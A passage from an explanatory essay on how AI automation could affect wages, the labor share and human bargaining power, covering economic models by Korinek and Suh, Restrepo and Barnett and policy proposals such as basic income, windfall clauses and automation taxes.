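*w* = *A*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) (*Y*/*L*)^(1/*σ*) (1−*Φ*)^(1/*σ*)

With capital of 10, labor of 1, productivity of 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, these simplify to *Y* = 1/(*Φ*²/10 + (1−*Φ*)²) and *w* = *Y*²(1−*Φ*)². If machines can do half the tasks, output is 1/(0.025 + 0.25), or about 3.6.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
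|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 10/11 (about 91%) | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first, automation raises the wage a great deal, because machines are plentiful and people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. The wage peaks when almost exactly 70 percent of tasks are automated. After that, workers crowd into so few tasks that each extra worker adds little. When 10/11 of tasks are automated, a worker is no scarcer than a unit of capital and earns the same. The wage has then fallen back to 1, although about a tenth of the tasks still need a human, and further automation doesn't change it.

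Up to the peak, the labor share falls while the wage rises. This happens when output per hour grows by a larger proportion than the share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that the United States and eleven other rich countries are still short of the peak. They estimate that when the American labor share falls by 1 percent of its level, the average wage rises by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

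The logic is sound, but the numbers are less reliable. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets; if labor's share of income falls because firms have gained the power to raise prices, wages fall with it. Their formula also uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars, so the estimate would change if they measured capital in thousands of dollars. Even if a little more automation would raise wages today, a lot more could still lower them.

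More capital can delay the fall in wages. In the example, going from 70 to 80 percent automation cuts the wage from 4.7 to 3.7, but if the capital stock doubles over the same period, the wage rises to 7.7. With unlimited capital, the wage would be 100 at 90 percent automation and 10,000 at 99 percent. At 100 percent it would be 1 again, because no task would be left that only people can do. The wage therefore depends heavily on whether machines will eventually be able to do the last few tasks.

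Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the dates for full automation from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
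| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows 18 percent a year. That figure follows directly from the assumed parameters, including the assumption that each unit of capital produces half its own value every year, so it is not much of a forecast. The four scenarios also hold *A* fixed. In an extension where AI does research and raises *A*, wages start growing again after the collapse, because the wage at full automation equals *A*.

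Everyone in the basic model has a job throughout, so the damage is to wages and the labor share. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which jobs can disappear. A job stays human as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. As machines take over more tasks, fewer such jobs remain, so workers' total income can fall even while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. Average wages could therefore look healthy late into the process. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern when workers differ in skill. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while the rest earn no more than a machine.

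### Jobs reserved for people

Society might refuse to automate some tasks even when it could. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, these tasks count as ones that machines can't do, so if there are enough of them, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible.

They also calculate that a government that cared only about wages would start holding back automation around year 14 in the baseline AGI scenario. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the country would eventually give up almost 100 percent of the output it could have had.

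Such jobs may not last. If AI judges are clearly fairer than human ones, it will become hard to justify letting humans decide whether people go free. Korinek expects many of these protections to erode, though he thinks jobs in which customers want a human could survive longer.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who helped develop the displacement and reinstatement framework, examines where the economy ends up once AGI exists and compute keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy must have more of to keep growing, and his possible examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that this includes the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

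His main result is that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

*output* = *A* × (*compute* + *compute equivalent of human skill*)

In this formula, *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A person's compute equivalent is the amount of compute needed to replace them in the task where that amount is largest. If it takes 5 units to replace a plumber's hour of paperwork and 50 to replace an hour of fixing pipes, the plumber should fix pipes, and will earn *A* × 50. Nobody will pay more, because 50 units of compute could do the same work. People who do supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn even less than their compute equivalent, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate that work.

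Human skill therefore adds to output but no longer multiplies it. Growth comes from compute, so labor becomes redundant for growth, although it still earns a wage. Labor's share of income falls toward zero because compute keeps growing and human skill doesn't. Suppose 8 billion people can each be replaced by 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of the range Restrepo cites for the human brain. Replacing all of them would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second. If the world's computers performed 10³⁰, people's share of income would be about 0.8 percent. Restrepo puts today's capacity at about 10²¹, so compute would first have to grow a billionfold, which would take 30 years if it doubled every year.

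Restrepo argues that AI would take part in all essential work, even though comparative advantage might seem to leave some of it to people. Otherwise the economy would become lopsided. Suppose that every house needs a design and a builder, that AI does all the designing, and that people can build 100 houses a year. With a million times more compute, there would be designs for vast numbers of houses but still only 100 houses a year, so it would make sense to move some compute into building. Similarly, in ordinary trade theory, a country far larger than its trading partner makes both goods and sets their prices.

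In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell responds to the common worry that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage when a robot does the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. He argues that the kilowatt-hour would then be very valuable, because it could produce so much. Restrepo's formula supports this argument. If every task needed half as much compute, *A* would double, each worker's compute equivalent would halve, and the wage would stay the same. A worker's wage falls when AI improves faster at that worker's tasks than at everything else.

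How suddenly wages adjust depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise in the process. If compute is plentiful but know-how is lacking, a group of workers can earn a large premium until AI can do the last of their tasks. Their pay then drops all at once.

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In *Discussion*, their published comments on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that chips are improving more slowly than they used to, and that automation can stay uneconomic long after it becomes possible. They cite an estimate that human workers would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. This objection has weakened. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, at least on tests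 of math, science and games.

### Whether the two models conflict

Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse, while Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. The two results are compatible because they use different starting points. In both papers, the final wage depends on the cost of the machine that could replace the worker. Restrepo compares that wage with what people earned in an economy with no compute, which is the first row of the table above. The wage is 1 in that row and 1 again at the end. Korinek and Suh emphasize the drop from the peak of 4.7.

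Today's workers already use many machines, so the peak wage is the more relevant comparison for them. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61 percent of tasks already automated. Someone earning the peak wage could lose almost four fifths of their pay even if wages were guaranteed not to fall below 1. Thompson and colleagues likewise doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

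Restrepo's proof starts by supposing that some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. They would produce as much per person as they did before AGI. Competitive markets already arrange production to get the most output, so the move can't increase the total. The workers must therefore have been adding at least that much where they were. Competitive markets also pay people what they add, so their wages can't have been lower than before AGI. Thompson and colleagues question this last step too, because the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

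Neither paper gives much guidance about how high the final wage would be in practice. Trammell argues that Korinek and Suh reached a low figure by holding one parameter fixed as machines became perfect substitutes for people, and that an equally reasonable choice would give a different answer. In his own example, people and robots both need ordinary equipment, and the final wage depends on how much equipment one could make with the resources that go into a robot. If equipment earns a third of income, the final wage is ten times higher when a robot takes a thousand times as many resources to build.

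### Scarce land and wages below subsistence

Restrepo's guarantee fails if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land, or energy if its supply is limited. People in the zone without AGI would have to bid against the AI economy for it, and might not be able to afford enough to produce what they used to. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still not fall. Wages alone could still fall, however, which would leave people who own no land worse off.

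Barnett bases his pessimistic forecast on this kind of scarcity. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive, at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. In his model, output depends on labor, capital and a fixed amount of land. AGI adds an enormous number of workers, and even if capital grows just as fast, each worker has less land to work with, which pushes wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution the same pressure kept most people poor, but wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died and labor became scarcer. Competition from machines removes that limit, because an AGI only has to cover its running costs, which could be far lower than a human's.

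The size of this effect depends on the share of income that goes to landowners. If they receive 10 percent, a thousandfold increase in both labor and capital cuts wages by half, and technology would only have to become twice as productive to offset the loss. Trammell notes that natural resources earn a small share of income today, and he considers the effect weak for now. It looks much stronger in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, where a fixed resource also earns 10 percent of income. Wages there peak after about ten years even with business-as-usual automation, but the simulation leaves out improvements in technology.

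Barnett agrees that innovation could keep wages up for many years, but he expects it to fail eventually because it must run into physical limits. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very distant future but hardly bears on the next 20 years. For that period he relies on AGIs multiplying faster than factories, roads and railways, the same race between automation and capital that Korinek and Suh describe. His probabilities are personal guesses, and the one for 20 years is harder to defend than his general claim that nothing in economics guarantees a living wage.

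Barnett's wage forecast does not imply that people would starve, because they can also live on investments, government payments or charity. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation, predicts that most people would become much better off even as their wages collapsed. That could happen only if people who now live on their wages came to receive a good part of the income from machines.

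## What people could lose besides their jobs, and the proposed remedies

A job gives people bargaining power as well as income, because an employer or a government that needs their work has to take some account of what they want. Having to earn a living also gives people a reason to learn difficult things, and often a sense of being needed. A monthly government payment could replace the income without providing these other benefits.

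### Income

There would be plenty of income to share. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), considers what AI could do if it learned any task as well as people can. Russell calculates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra income is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. He assumes that machines apply existing technology everywhere, without any revolutionary inventions. But he warns that companies, elites or countries might hoard the benefits, and that land and human attention would become relatively more expensive.

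The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, according to Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026). Both involve the same amount of work, but the unemployed have no wage, so whether the extra leisure is welcome depends on how the income is shared.

The pessimistic view assumes that the owners of machines would keep most of the gains. Rich countries already redistribute income, spending about a fifth of national output on pensions, health care and other social programs. But they built those programs when employers needed workers and armies needed soldiers. The argument about income therefore depends on whether people would keep enough power to demand a share of the gains.

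### Bargaining power

Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that people keep their bargaining power when AI extends what they can do, because employers still need them. When AI imitates people instead, they become easy to replace. They may then lose both their wages and the political influence they would need to change their situation, which is the trap in the title. Brynjolfsson thinks businesses have too much incentive to automate, partly because American law taxes labor more heavily than capital. He wants policy to favor AI that helps workers. This would be useful while machines still do some tasks badly, but AGI could do those tasks too.

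In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to the whole of society. Companies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people. As AI replaces workers, officials and artists, they have less need to respond to people, and losing influence over one can weaken people's influence over the others. For example, a company that earns its money from AI can lobby for laws that speed up automation. People could lose influence in this way even if no AI is hostile and nobody plans it.

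*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a big assumption, because chip factories and power grids depend on functioning institutions, and voters who see their influence slipping may restrict AI while they still can.

Luke Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, focuses on the state. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. He and Rudolf Laine developed the idea into an essay series, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The argument has three steps:

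1. Governments and companies invest in people because people's labor funds them and keeps them in power.
2. AGI replaces that labor.
3. Governments and companies therefore lose much of their incentive to invest in people.

Drago and Laine fear that whoever holds power at that point could keep it permanently.

Oil states provide a rough test. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) supported a version of this, finding that oil exporters among 113 countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Many oil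 exporters may already have been autocratic when oil was found there.

Qatar and Kuwait complicate the argument further. Both give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs, although oil and gas, rather than citizens' labor, pay for them. Citizens have kept their income without gaining much say over their rulers. Migrants do most of the work in both countries but receive far less. Being needed evidently doesn't protect people unless they can refuse to work, and for decades these migrants could not change employers without permission.

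Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and later put much of the revenue into a public fund, now worth about $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per resident. It has remained a democracy with generous public services. But it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it never stopped needing workers, since oil and gas make up only about a fifth of its output. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but its institutions have not been tested in an economy that doesn't need workers.

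The first step in Drago and Laine's argument also looks too strong. Governments spend heavily on retired people, whose labor no longer funds anything, because retired people vote. A defender could reply that elections bind a government only if officials, police and soldiers enforce the result, and AI might replace them too. The argument seems to depend mainly on this possibility, because the danger would be much greater if AI controlled the police and army than if it only did most office work.

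Some readers have objected that AGI might have aims of its own, and so would not be a resource anyone could own. Drago answers that he is comparing the incentives that AGI and oil create, not claiming that AGI would behave like oil. But if AGI did have its own aims, the people who now hold power might lose it too.

### Purpose and competence

Russell draws on Keynes in *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the third of his BBC Reith Lectures (December 2021). He explains technological unemployment with the example of a paintbrush. If the only brushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of years of labor, and nobody would hire a house painter. Wider brushes make painting affordable, and thousands of painters find work. Rollers and spray guns make it cheaper still, but most people who want their houses painted already have them painted, so the number of painters starts to fall.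 Once one person can supervise a hundred painting robots, hardly any painters are left.

The example shows how technology can create jobs in a trade for decades and then destroy them, as happened in textiles. It does not show that total employment will peak and then fall, because people who save money on painting can spend it elsewhere. Russell acknowledges this effect but expects AGI to reduce employment in "virtually all sectors", according to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary of the talks. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he asked how many people would keep their jobs if everyone had a more cheerful twin who worked for nothing, and answered "zero". People might still keep their jobs in that case, but for almost no pay.

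Russell also takes up Keynes's "permanent problem" of how to live well without economic need. Keynes wrote that "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". Russell agrees that training is the difficulty, because schools prepare children for economic roles and nobody has much experience preparing them for anything else. Unlike Keynes, he would keep many people in paid work, in "interpersonal professions" such as child care, tutoring, therapy and care for the elderly. He thinks people have an advantage over machines in this work because they know what it is like to hit their thumb with a hammer or to lose a parent.

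These jobs mostly pay badly now. In McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, Russell contrasts a $6-an-hour babysitter with an orthopedic surgeon who charges $6,000. The surgeon can draw on centuries of medical research and ten years of training, but there is very little science of how one person can improve another's life. Russell wants to build that science so that care becomes a skilled profession.

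Russell's interviewer, James Manyika, suggested that machines might show empathy better than people. Russell replied that he wants someone who actually cares about him. That is a good reason to prefer a human, but it has little to do with the new science, because AI could learn whatever the science discovers. The babysitter's pay would have to depend on parents being willing to pay extra for a person.

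Russell's other concern is enfeeblement, his term for people losing skills and self-reliance because machines do everything for them. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what they need to keep civilization going, roughly ten years for each person who has ever lived. They had to learn it because books can store knowledge but can't apply it. If machines can do both, he said in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the habit of learning might "decay very rapidly". His favorite illustration is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people depend entirely on a machine they no longer understand.

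Enfeeblement is a different worry from Keynes's, which was that idle people would be miserable. Enfeebled people might be perfectly happy, but they would be unable to tell whether the machines were running things well, or to take over if the machines were running them badly. Enfeeblement could also begin while everyone still has a job.

There is some evidence that using AI can erode people's skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent afterward when they worked without it. The study was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop.

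Chess is a more hopeful case. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but millions of people still study the game, and strong players use computers to improve. People clearly do learn things that machines do better, though it is less clear that enough of them would learn tedious but important subjects, such as how to audit a bank. Russell thinks well-designed AI should sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually stop tying their child's shoelaces. But customers may well prefer an AI that does the task for them.

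In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be left for people to do if technology had solved every practical problem. Nottingham quotes him describing the exercise as "investigating what we can hope will happen if things go well". Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs people's paid work, from deep redundancy, in which unpaid effort loses its point too. For example, a parent without a job can still raise a child, but a robot might do that better, and a pill might give a runner the same fitness as running.

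Bostrom thinks life could still be good. People could enjoy experiences and activities for their own sake and set artificial goals, as they do in games. They could also keep some purposes that nobody else can fulfill for them, such as honoring a promise to a friend in person. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, doubts that boredom will be the problem soon. He expects a "surfeit of meaning" while people rebuild all their institutions around AI. His prediction is plausible for the transition, but AI able to do every task could do most of the rebuilding.

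The title of Restrepo's paper, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to a milder loss, in which people could keep working but growth would no longer depend on them. That might bother someone who took pride in keeping the country's lights on, but probably not a singer whose audience loves her.

*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) found that unemployment reduced Germans' life satisfaction much more than the lost income could explain. Status seems to be part of the reason. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they retired, which gave them a more respectable status, even though they were no more likely to be working.

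Work itself also seems to help. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, money without work, or neither. The work improved their well-being considerably more than the money did, and about two thirds of those employed were willing to work temporarily without pay. The refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. If nobody had to work, the stigma of unemployment would probably fade, but people would still need something worthwhile to do, whether or not it was a job.

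### Paying people without wages

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. One of the largest American trials of unconditional cash gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that people who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the comparison group. They also worked about 1.3 hours less a week and earned about $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments. They spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement had faded by the second year.

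The trial suggests that most people don't stop working when they receive $12,000 a year. It can't show what would happen if jobs disappeared, or if everyone received the money. Paying the same sum to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. That would be affordable in an economy that AI had made several times larger. But a basic income replaces lost income without restoring bargaining power, because people would depend on a government that could cut the payments.

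Nottingham suggests pairing a basic income with one to five hours of work a year. People would check decisions that AI systems were unsure about and take responsibility for what the systems did on their behalf. Everyone would have a small role, but people would not stay competent at a job they did for at most five hours a year.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a binding agreement under which AI companies would give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays 1 percent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that. With world output at about $115 trillion, a company earning $2.3 trillion would pay about $240 billion. Companies might sign because such profits seem unlikely now. But the clause would matter only if a company became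 enormously rich, and that company might then be powerful enough to ignore the agreement.

Public ownership would give people a claim that is harder to withdraw. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. He has since suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. Company shares can carry votes as well as dividends, so owning them could protect some of people's bargaining power, but very little if a government held the shares and citizens only received checks. Drago and Laine therefore also want to spread control of AI itself widely and to strengthen democratic institutions before AGI arrives.

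### Taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms can automate so much that they hurt their own profits. Displaced workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce sales. A firm that replaces a worker gets all of the cost saving but only part of the lost sales, because its rivals lose the rest.

With the paper's illustrative parameters converted into dollars, a task costs $100 if a person does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 in income elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales, or $5 per firm if it has seven equal firms.

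Fitting AI into a firm also gets harder as automation spreads. The extra cost of automating one more task is $10 when a firm has automated 10 percent of its tasks, $50 at 50 percent, and so on. A firm acting alone and seven firms acting together would stop at different points:

*alone*: (70 − 5) / 100 = 65 percent of tasks

*together*: (70 − 35) / 100 = 35 percent of tasks

Compared with no automation, stopping at 35 percent raises profits by about $6 per job, while going to 65 percent raises them by less than $2. But each firm does better by automating more, whatever its rivals do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last.

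| Policy | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Basic income | 65% |
| Tax on profits | 65% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% |

A basic income doesn't change a firm's choice to automate, because everyone receives it whether or not they have a job. It raises each firm's sales by a fixed amount, but automating another task still saves the firm $70 and costs it $5 in sales. A tax on profits shrinks the gain from automation and the loss of sales in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the choice either. The $30 automation tax makes each firm pay for the sales the other six lose when it automates.

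Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that this does not apply to every kind of basic income. Payments only to displaced workers would help by replacing lost spending, and so would retraining. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

The model covers a single industry and, in its basic version, assumes that owners spend nothing on that industry's products. Owners would presumably spend or invest the money elsewhere, so the economy as a whole would lose fewer sales than the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when owners spend some of their income in the industry. A government could also support demand with tax cuts, as the United States did in 1964. The case for the tax therefore seems stronger for a rapid wave of layoffs than for permanent full automation.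 If only one country imposed the tax, firms might move their automated work abroad, as Ricardo feared they would if a country discouraged machinery.

An automation tax could preserve some jobs, and with them some of workers' bargaining power and opportunities to maintain their skills. But it would keep people in work that machines could do more cheaply, and the savings given up would grow as AI improved.

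### Proposals in 2026

AI companies have begun to endorse some of these ideas. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) called for a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI. It also suggested relying more on taxes on capital and testing a four-day week without a pay cut. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for progressive taxation in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). These recommendations to governments do not commit the companies to pay anything, as a windfall clause would.

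Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that workers in industries disrupted by AI might need some form of basic income and support for retraining. A basic income was not government policy, but he said people in government were discussing it.
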